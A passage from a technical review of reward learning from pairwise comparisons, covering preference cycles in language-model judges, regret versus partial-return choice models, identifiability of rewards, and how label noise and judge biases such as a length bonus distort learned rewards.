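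The constant share of cycles isn't evidence against a hidden score, because the number of people was varied by taking random subsets of one set of comparisons. A random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the full set, whatever produced the comparisons.

In the comparison of the models, Qwen's rankings were the most stable from one run to the next, yet its choices contained the most cycles on three of the four datasets. Conversely, a judge that picked a ranking at random for each run and stuck to it would never produce a cycle within a run, but its labels pooled across runs would be close to 50:50 on every pair.

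### One utility or several orderings

The strongest evidence for a single hidden reward comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They fitted one utility function to each model's choices, which gives each outcome a number, as a reward function does. The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

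Chawla and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and every model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders.

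For each model and task, the study measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. It compared this with choices simulated from a single ordering with random noise, without assuming any particular curve. In nearly all cases, the real choices fell short by significantly more than the simulated ones. Different wordings and orders might have created a mixture, so the study repeated the test with both held fixed. The violations were then significant in every case.

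In one set of choices, for example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then tried explaining the choices with up to five orderings. For each judgment, their model selects one ordering at random and applies a noisy version of the Bradley-Terry model to it. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

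Gemma 4 31B needed a mixture of about three orderings for jokes, but only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes. The test had still rejected a single noisy ordering in those last three cases, so the model's choices must have departed from one ordering in detectable ways that extra orderings didn't capture.

Some of the orderings look more like confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third of the 50 cities in two orderings that together accounted for 41% of judgments, and forty-first in its main ordering. City populations have a correct order, so at least some of these orderings must be wrong. The same could be true of a judge of helpfulness, but there is no known correct order to check its judgments against.

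Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from how they model noise. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which draws each option's score from a bell curve with a centre and spread specific to that option. The models that Chawla and colleagues rejected give every option the same noise, so they don't include this one.

In the example with two rankings, A's curve can have a wide spread and a centre slightly above B's, while B and C have almost no spread and B's centre is just above C's. A then beats each rival about 60% of the time, and B beats C almost every time. A single utility function with unequal noise therefore fits labels that came from two conflicting rankings. The centres of its curves put A first, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first.

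The good fit in *Utility Engineering* is therefore compatible with several orderings, and a single utility function can still produce choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity. Cycles in the majority choices are better evidence against a single utility function. A Thurstonian model can't produce them, because the option with the higher mean utility always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman form such a cycle, which counts against both kinds of single-utility model.

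The choice of models and options explains more of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models they tested, while the other study used small and medium-sized models. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used also ranged widely, from parrots to property rights, and options that are far apart in value seldom form cycles. Two answers from the same chatbot are usually much closer in value. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure also counted only which option each model chose more often, so it is a fair test of whether the choices follow a ranking, but not of whether the gaps in reward are consistent.

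### Whether the amounts agree

Ford and colleagues tested the sizes of the gaps directly by asking for them in dollars. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for the most the person would pay for a certain flight, apartment or hotel room. They also named two priced options and asked how much one price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

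The answers should agree if one dollar value lies behind each option. If a person would pay $180 for one room and $240 for another, and both cost $200, the price of the better room should have to rise by $60 for the person to like both equally. The test allowed any value for each option but assumed that an extra dollar always matters the same amount. The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation couldn't explain a large mismatch.

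No model passed on all nine groups of questions, one for each combination of a preference description and a type of purchase. Five models failed on all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and 18.9 to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different design, with only three rooms at three prices each, so it isn't clear whether the larger errors come from the models or from that design.

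The order of the options was much more consistent than the amounts. The two kinds of question gave clearly opposite preferences in only 2 to 13% of cases. A model can therefore have a fairly stable ranking and still give no stable answer about *how much* better one option is. This is compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, which didn't depend on stated amounts.

Preference labels don't contain dollar amounts, so these results don't directly test a Bradley-Terry reward. But a reward model learns its reward gaps from how often the judge makes each choice, or from the judge's stated probabilities, and these also depend on how the judge is asked. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely a judge spread its probability over the possible verdicts. When GPT-4o ranked pairs from one benchmark,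 the average standard deviation was 0.065 if it answered immediately and 0.002 if it reasoned first, on a scale from 0 to 1. The near-certain verdicts imply much larger reward gaps, and at most one of the two sets of gaps can describe a fixed hidden reward.

Switching from comparisons to ratings can change which answer a judge prefers. Feng and colleagues found that a judge's separate scores for two answers matched its direct comparison of them in 46 to 78% of cases on the easier sets. On the harder sets, the two matched in only 42% of cases for the best judge. A developer who mixes ratings and comparisons in one dataset may be adding another hidden context.

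It is not known whether people would do better on these tests. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, and they note that a question's wording also changes what people say they would pay. The right comparison would be to ask the same questions of the people who wrote the preference descriptions. This would show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, and which kind of question gets answers closer to what those people want.

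### Consistent judges that are wrong about people

A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Its choices would all fit one reward, the number of words, but it would still be a bad judge. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency checks can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. The dollar test has the same limitation, since a model could give values that agree perfectly with one another but that the person would reject.

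Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones. If a person's values fit one dollar scale and a model's answers about that person don't, some of those answers must be wrong, though the test can't show which.

A set of preferences can also be more consistent because it is less varied. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, and both protected children and pregnant women. The model's ordering did not reflect the 26% of human choices that put doctors and executives first. One reward would fit Gemma's labels more easily than the crowd's, partly because Gemma's labels leave out the views of people who disagree with the majority.

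## What comparisons can reveal about a hidden reward

Even if a hidden reward exists, the assumed choice model is exactly right and a developer can collect unlimited labels, many different reward functions may fit those labels equally well. This does no harm if they all lead to the same behaviour. Researchers call a reward identifiable when unlimited labels would rule out every reward function except those that lead to the same behaviour.

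### Constants that comparisons can't detect

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so labels can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every score. For language models, both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and 300 to every answer to another, and every label would be as likely as before. If a poem written for one prompt scores 4 and a recipe written for another scores 2, the poem therefore isn't necessarily the better answer.

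Training with the KL penalty doesn't depend on these constants either. Adding a constant to the rewards for a prompt multiplies the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ of every answer by the same factor, and normalizing the probabilities cancels that factor.

For an agent that acts over many steps, adding a constant to each step's reward can reverse the goal. If a robot in a corridor has a true reward of −1 per step until it reaches a door, its best plan is to walk straight there. Adding 2 to each step's reward raises the total of every three-step clip from before the robot arrives by 6, so comparisons between these clips produce the same labels. But each step now earns +1, so the robot does best by never arriving. From five steps away, walking straight to the door earns 5, while wandering for 100 steps earns 100.

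Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that this problem affects any task in which attempts can vary in length. If every attempt lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to each and does not change how they rank. They suggest this may partly explain why researchers so often make tasks run for a fixed number of steps.

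Another remedy is to include clips in which the robot arrives early and count the remaining steps as zero. A clip in which it arrives after one step then totals −1, and one in which it is still walking at the end totals −3. Adding 2 to the reward for each step taken changes these totals to 1 and 3, so the two reward functions predict opposite labels. However, labellers may not value the time after arrival at exactly zero. They might reasonably prefer an early arrival because the robot could then start another job.

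*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions can be distinguished using different kinds of comparison. If labellers compare clips of any length and make errors at exactly the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts, unlimited labels determine the reward of every step that can occur. This is consistent with the corridor example because the result allows comparisons with an empty clip, which people would not normally be asked to make. The empty clip has a total reward of zero, so a step with a reward of −1 loses to it 73% of the time, and the step's reward can be calculated from that frequency.

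If labellers compare only complete attempts, some ambiguity returns. Give each state (each situation the agent can be in) a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent the change in potential at every step. Ignoring discounting, the new reward is

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a complete attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel and only those of the first and last states remain. If all starting states share one potential and all final states have a potential of zero, every attempt's total changes by the same amount. No comparison of complete attempts can detect this, but it is harmless, because such changes never affect which policies are best.

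*UBP2*, a 2026 paper on learning from comparisons with fewer labels, assumes this ambiguity and describes the learned reward as a proxy, one of many functions that would produce the same choices as the true one. That description is sensible, but the corridor shows that functions that produce the same choices don't always lead to the same behaviour.

### Judging by outcomes or by decisions

In the corridor example, every three-step clip from before the robot arrives totals −3, whether the robot walks towards the door or away from it. A labeller who compared two of these clips by total reward would have to choose at random, but most people would surely pick the clip in which the robot gets closer.

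Most work on agents still assumes the partial return model, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the total rewards of two segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

Here $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in a segment are. Their model uses two quantities. The value $V^*(s)$ is the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it acts as well as possible. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and acts as well as possible after that. The difference between them is the cost of choosing $a$, and a segment's regret is the sum of these costs:

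$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

In the corridor, a step towards the door has no regret, while a step away has a regret of 2 because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. Three steps in the wrong direction have a total regret of 6, so under this model the labeller has a 99.8% chance of picking the robot that approaches the door.

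When chance plays no part, a segment's regret simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_\sigma r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

which shows what partial return leaves out, namely where the segment starts and where it ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a scrape costs 5, a crash costs 100 and nothing else matters:

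| Clip | Value at the start | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A comparison based on partial return favours the car that is about to crash, because the crash happens after the clip ends, whereas one based on regret favours the driver who made the best of a bad situation.

The two models also differ in how luck affects the score. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket scores well under partial return, but under regret, buying a ticket is a mistake whether or not it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a third model separately. This model scores a segment by its change in expected return, which is the reward collected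 plus the value at the end, minus the value at the start. The score matches regret when chance plays no part, but unlike regret, it is higher when a lottery ticket wins.

The main objection to regret is that it requires the labeller to know, at least roughly, what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (2026) raises this objection and proposes an intermediate model, which takes some account of what happens after a segment but assumes the labeller knows less.

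### What labels identify under each model

Knox and colleagues proved that labels based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the hidden one. The proof assumes unlimited labels on every possible pair of segments of a given length. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal. The segments that no other segment beats are therefore exactly those with only optimal actions. They show which actions are best in each state, which determines the optimal policies. The proof holds even if the labeller makes random errors, as long as the segment with less regret is preferred more than half the time.

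They also proved that partial return can fail to identify such a reward in three settings. One is the corridor problem, where attempts vary in length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the goal.

Labels without errors can also fail to determine which action is best. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or gamble at even odds of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should refuse. A labeller who always picks the higher total will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing for either prize, so the labels can't determine whether the agent should gamble. A labeller who judges by regret will prefer gambling to playing safe when the prize is 11, even if the gamble loses.

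If the labeller makes Bradley-Terry errors, the labels do contain the answer, but finding it may take a great many of them. The labeller wrongly picks the safe option over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 when it is 9. Skalse and colleagues also stress that results like these depend heavily on the precise form of the errors, and Knox and colleagues call relying on the errors "an undesirable crutch". In some environments, though, Skalse and colleagues show that even labels without errors determine everything about the reward except its scale.

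In the remaining setting, each segment is a single step. Many agents discount the future, multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 one step later. The delayed reward is worth 2.7 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, so waiting is better, but only 0.6 if $\gamma$ is 0.2. Under partial return, comparisons of single steps reveal the rewards of 1 and 3 but nothing about $\gamma$. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language models trained from human comparisons are in this setting, because each labelled answer counts as one step. Not knowing $\gamma$ matters only if a developer wants the reward to add up over a whole conversation.

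The guarantee for regret holds only in the environment where the labellers judged the segments. Regret depends on the reward only through $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which are averages over what might happen next. Labels based on regret therefore can't distinguish a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 from one that wins 1 or loses nothing, since at even odds both are worth 0.5 on average. If the first gamble is the real one and the odds of winning later drop to 10%, it is worth −7.9, but an agent that learned the second would still value it at 0.1 and keep gambling. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a reward can depend on where an action leads, any data that could be computed from $Q^*$ leaves the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the consequences of actions change. This is a risk for a developer who trains a robot in simulation and then uses the learned reward in the real world.

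### Which model describes people better

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test the models on people. A van moves around a 10-by-10 grid, and each move subtracts 1 from the score, or 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. The researchers explained these rewards as dollar amounts, let participants play practice rounds and then showed each participant 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments.

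The researchers collected data from 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They removed 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring to hit a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 labels. Because the researchers had set the reward themselves, they could calculate each model's prediction for every pair. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out labels was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

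Regret clearly fits better, but neither fits very well. These losses mean that people's answers had a typical probability of about 54% under partial return and 56% under regret. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, which helped tell the models apart, but the difference could be smaller on ordinary clips.

A more flexible model, with separate weights for the value at the start, the partial return and the value at the end, shows where regret is inaccurate. Under regret the weights would be −1, 1 and 1, and under partial return 0, 1 and 0. The best fit, scaled so that the partial return also has a weight of 1, was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.55. People seem to have given almost as much weight to where the van ended up as regret predicts, but only about half as much to where it started.

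The choice model also affected what an agent learned from these labels. On a scale where random moves score 0 and optimal play scores 1, the agent scored 0.999 with the reward fitted using regret and −12.7 with the one fitted using partial return. These figures come from a version of the dataset without the pairs in which a segment ends early, and the invisible constant is enough to explain the failure of partial return. When the researchers included those pairs, both models produced near-optimal play with about 180 labels or more. Much of the poor performance from assuming partial return could therefore be avoided without changing the choice model, though regret succeeded more often with fewer labels.

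Knox and colleagues also asked how well each model would do if labellers followed it perfectly. They generated 100 random delivery tasks, had each model label the same pairs of segments and then fitted a reward to each model's own labels. The table gives the number of tasks in which the resulting policy was near-optimal:

| Labels per task | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
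| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Some of regret's lead probably comes from information that isn't in the labels. To compute regret, the learning program has to estimate the best behaviour under each candidate reward, using knowledge of how the grid works. Making this estimate takes little computation in a small grid but is much harder for a real robot.

The gap between partial return and regret was wider in a separate test with gambles. When a gamble could win 1,000 or lose 50, partial return failed in all ten tasks, even with random errors in its labels, while regret succeeded in all ten. With such large differences in reward, the informative errors are presumably too rare to appear among 3,000 labels.

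### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people do judge by regret, it is puzzling that methods based on partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offered an explanation in 2023. The fitting program only looks for a function whose sum over each segment explains the choices. When the choices follow partial return, that function is the reward. When they follow regret, it is the optimal advantage function,

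$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

which is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed. In the corridor, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the door, −1 for bumping into a wall and staying put, and −2 for a step away. The true reward is −1 for all three.

A developer who trains an agent on the exact advantage function, believing it to be the reward, will still get an optimal policy. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking a best action. Learning is also easier than with the true reward, because the agent can recognize a good action immediately instead of working out its later consequences. In the researchers' simulations, agents trained on the advantage function needed less practice than agents trained on the true reward.

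The fitted function is only an approximation, and comparisons of equal-length segments still can't show whether a constant has been added to every value. Suppose the fitted values in the corridor are all 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the door earns 1.5 and bumping into the wall earns 0.5. A robot trained with these values as rewards can collect 0.5 per step forever by bumping into the wall, and it will never go through the door. A robot that takes the highest-valued action in each state will still walk straight to the door, since adding a constant doesn't change which action has the highest value.

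More generally, if an agent can earn a positive total by returning to a state it has already visited, it will never finish. If every such loop has a negative total, it will always finish, even when it would do better to carry on. Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the fitted function in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two uses performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better. The mistake was usually harmless, but when it mattered, an arbitrary result of the fitting determined whether the agent sought or avoided the end of the task.

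Including segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero after it ends, again helps because it moves the highest value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. The developer could also subtract the highest value in each state, which would remove the bias completely. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if the labels had followed partial return.

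They reinterpret the training of chatbots in the same way. Developers usually train a chatbot to write the highest-scoring reply to each message, without adding up scores over the conversation. If the scores are rewards, this ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and it is hard to see why it should work. If the scores are advantages, they already include those later effects, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. However, this reinterpretation assumes that labellers think ahead about the conversation when they compare two replies, and the evidence for the regret model comes from a delivery game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the choice models largely disappears when each comparison covers a single reply. They expect the difference to matter more for language models that make long series of decisions.

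### Consequences for scripted teachers

Scripted teachers normally judge by partial return. In the earlier example, B-Pref's oracle preferred the robot that fell over to the one that ended up walking, but most people would probably choose the one still standing. The algorithms in that benchmark also assume partial return, which matches how the scripted teacher judges but may not match how real labellers do. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well an algorithm would learn from people who judge by the quality of the decisions.

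The benchmark could also be unfair to a better algorithm. Knox and colleagues fitted each preference model to labels generated by the other. The partial return model did better on regret-based labels than the regret model did on labels based on partial return. An algorithm that assumes regret might therefore work well with people but poorly with a standard scripted teacher.

The teacher's rule is hard to replace. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids partial return because it doesn't match human judgments, but regret took too much computation to calculate in the realistic tasks that the paper studies. Its simulated labels instead follow the change in expected return. For complete attempts that begin in the same state, this is the same as comparing total rewards, since nothing happens before or after them. Labelling complete attempts therefore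 avoids most of the dispute over which rule the teacher should follow, although people would take much longer to watch them than to watch two-second clips.

Labels from a language model may need a different assumption about errors. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had a language model compare imagined summaries of what an agent might achieve, such as fewer critical Covid cases under a strict lockdown or more cases under a looser one. They argue that the Bradley-Terry model was meant for human behaviour, and that it makes more sense to treat a language model's choices as free of random error. Their method then looks for feature weights that satisfy all the labels. Without random errors, the labels don't directly show how much better one option is, but comparing many mixtures of cases and restrictions can still narrow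 down how the language model trades one against the other.

An AI judge that compares video clips could judge them by their outcomes or by the decisions made in them, and the wording of its prompt might determine which. In the 2025 experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, changing only the question moved people's choices towards the intended choice model in some cases. Training people to apply a model worked better, but for one of the models the training failed when they had to apply it to a new task, possibly because they were tired. A developer can at least give a judge the same instructions for every pair and then fit the reward with the choice model that matches those instructions.

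## How errors in the labels enter the learned reward

Suppose answer A's reward is 2 higher than answer B's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks A 88% of the time. If a faulty program then flips one label in ten at random, A's share of the labels falls to 80%. The reward fitted to these labels still ranks A above B, but the gap shrinks from 2 to about 1.4.

A systematic error can do more damage. Suppose a judge adds 1.5 to the reward of the longer of two answers. If the longer answer is worse by 1, the judge treats it as better by 0.5 and picks it 62% of the time. A judge without this bias would pick it 27% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of +0.5 instead of −1, so it ranks the worse answer higher.

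Random flips can't do this to a pair that the judge compares directly. If the judge picks the better answer with probability $p$ and the program flips a share $\epsilon$ of the labels, the better answer ends up with a share of

$$(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)$$

which stays above one half as long as $p$ is above one half and $\epsilon$ is below it.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Let $r(y)$ be the true reward of an answer and $b(y)$ the bonus that a biased judge gives it for something irrelevant, such as its length. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are then

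$$\big[r(A) + b(A)\big] - \big[r(B) + b(B)\big]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a hidden reward of $r + b$. The labels fit the model perfectly, so the developer can't detect the error from the loss.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted reward converges to the real one up to a constant, assuming the labels follow the real reward. Labels from the judge that favors long answers follow $r + b$ instead, so the fitted reward converges to $r + b$ up to a constant.

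Collecting more labels makes things worse in one sense, because the majority becomes less likely to favour the better answer by luck. In the example, a single label has a 38% chance of favouring the better answer. The majority of 11 labels favours it 20% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels less than 1% of the time. Few datasets have 101 labels on one pair, but nearly every pair differs in length, so a neural network can learn the bonus from many different pairs.

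Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, found the same split between errors in a different setting. They consider an agent that sees only part of its situation, as a chatbot sees a user's words but not the user's goals. The learner estimates the hidden part with a model of how situations change, then uses these estimates to explain the comparisons. The bound on the reward error has one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate. Another term depends on how accurate the learner's model is, and more comparisons do not reduce it. This second error can occur even when the labels are good, because the learner attributes them to the wrong situations.

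### When the learned reward depends on which pairs were compared

A bias that adds a fixed bonus to each answer at least leaves a single reward for the fit to find. Often no reward fits the labels, for instance when they mix several principles. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fitting program finds in that case. They showed that, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the Bradley-Terry loss equals

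$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w(A,B)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{actual choice probabilities} \,\|\, \text{predicted choice probabilities}\big)$$

where $w(A,B)$ is the share of all comparisons that involve the pair A and B. The KL divergence here measures how badly the fitted reward predicts the choices on that pair.

If some reward predicts every pair correctly, the weights don't matter, because all the divergences can be zero at once. Otherwise, the program trades off errors across pairs, giving more weight to the pairs that appear most often. A pair that nobody compared has a weight of zero. Two developers who use the same judge and answers can therefore learn different rewards if they sample different pairs.

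Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 artificial items and two sets of choice probabilities that had the same best-fitting reward. The Bradley-Terry model could reproduce only one set exactly. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted reward approached the same target for both. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set the model could reproduce, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the other. Most of the remaining 6.6 points presumably comes from the mismatch between the model and that set, which more data wouldn't remove.

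Even random flips can cause this problem. When a program flips 10% of labels, the better answer wins at most 90% of the time, so the log-odds never exceed 2.2 however large the true gap is. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 0, 3, 6 and 7, and the developer compares the 3 with the 0, the 6 with the 3, and the 7 only with the 0. Each true gap of 3 shrinks to about 1.8, so the answer worth 6 gets a learned reward of 3.7. The gap of 7 shrinks to 2.2. The best answer therefore scores 1.5 points below the second best, even though the better answer wins most of the comparisons for every pair in the dataset. Comparing all six pairs equally often would restore the correct order.

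Developers can roughly predict whether a reward will fit constructed preferences from how the answers were produced. As shown earlier, the Bradley-Terry model always fits labels from two fixed sources that write their answers independently. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may not fit when a developer makes the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the winning answer then depends on the losing one.

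The choice of pairs also affects accuracy on real data. In another experiment, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. The one trained on SHP, a collection of Reddit comparisons, was right 78% of the time, and two trained on datasets that emphasize safety were right 74% and 75%. The researchers attribute much of the gap to how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. That seems plausible, but the labels in the four datasets also came from different sources, and another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test, so some of the lost accuracy may be disagreement about what makes an answer good.

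### Whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward

No choice model is exactly right, so developers want to know whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Most of the theory on this question is about demonstrations, where a learner infers the reward from someone's actions. The learner needs an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, which serves the same purpose as the choice model for comparisons.

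Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The first applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible human whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, in every situation and under every reward, but for whom the learner's squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are the ones this human is most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

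The proof relies on a contrived case. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether high or low numbers give more reward. The learner sees one pick, close to 1, and infers that high numbers give more reward. But suppose that people for whom low numbers give more reward also have a preference for that exact number, a billion times stronger than for the numbers around it. This preference covers such a narrow range that it barely changes their overall behaviour. Anyone who knew about it would infer from the same pick that low numbers give more reward. Hong and colleagues give a similar example and consider it unlikely to arise in practice.

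This trick doesn't work with a choice between two answers, because there is no narrow range in which to hide a large change. Comparisons have a milder problem when one answer nearly always wins, because a tiny error in the choice probability then becomes a large error in the reward gap. If an answer wins 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9, and if it wins 99.99% of the time, the gap is 9.2. This is why *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. The error can make an already large gap larger or smaller, but it doesn't reverse it.

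The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rise in some reward parameter has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't turn them towards vanilla. When the condition holds for both the real person and the assumed model, the expected error satisfies

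$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's actual and assumed behaviour, and the average on the right is over the situations $s$ the person encounters. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. The bound on the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ is proportional to the behaviour model's average error, so halving the guaranteed distance requires a model with a quarter of the error.

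The same argument works for a single compared pair, with the reward gap in place of $\theta$. The constant $c$ becomes the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ between the true and the learned gap, where $p$ is the choice probability. For the judge that likes long answers, the divergence from an unbiased judge is 0.27 and $c$ is 0.20, so the squared error can be at most 2.8. The actual squared error is $1.5^2$, or 2.25, which is within the bound. The theorem allows an error this large because the judge's strong bias makes its choices very different from the ones the developer assumes, and it guarantees a small error only when that difference is small.

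Hong and colleagues also apply the bound to particular biases, but the results are too loose to be very useful. For people who undervalue delayed rewards, they bound the divergence in terms of the difference between the true and assumed discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this bound is 400. By comparison, someone who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.4 from a model that picks among the four at random.

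The experiments are more informative. In three small grid worlds, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth a larger, unknown amount. Its moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this randomness or undervalued delayed rewards, but the learner assumed they did neither. Small departures from the assumed behaviour led to small errors in the estimated value of the goal. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play.

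They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow for gravity. As the learner's model of the player shifted from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved. But the reward in all these tests had a single unknown parameter. A reward model for language has billions, so an error can distort it in many more ways.

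Larger biases can make the learned reward less accurate than the learner's initial guess. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with biases such as optimism and short-sightedness. When the learner treated a systematic bias as random noise, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. But when the learner knew the bias, many biased demonstrators revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones. For example, a rational driver might merge in the same way whether or not they care about speed, while a short-sighted driver who cares about speed pulls out to pass. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noise.

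This lesson probably applies to AI judges too. The 1.5-point bonus for length does harm because the developer attributes it to quality, whereas a developer who knew about the bonus could subtract it.

### Mistakes about the alternatives

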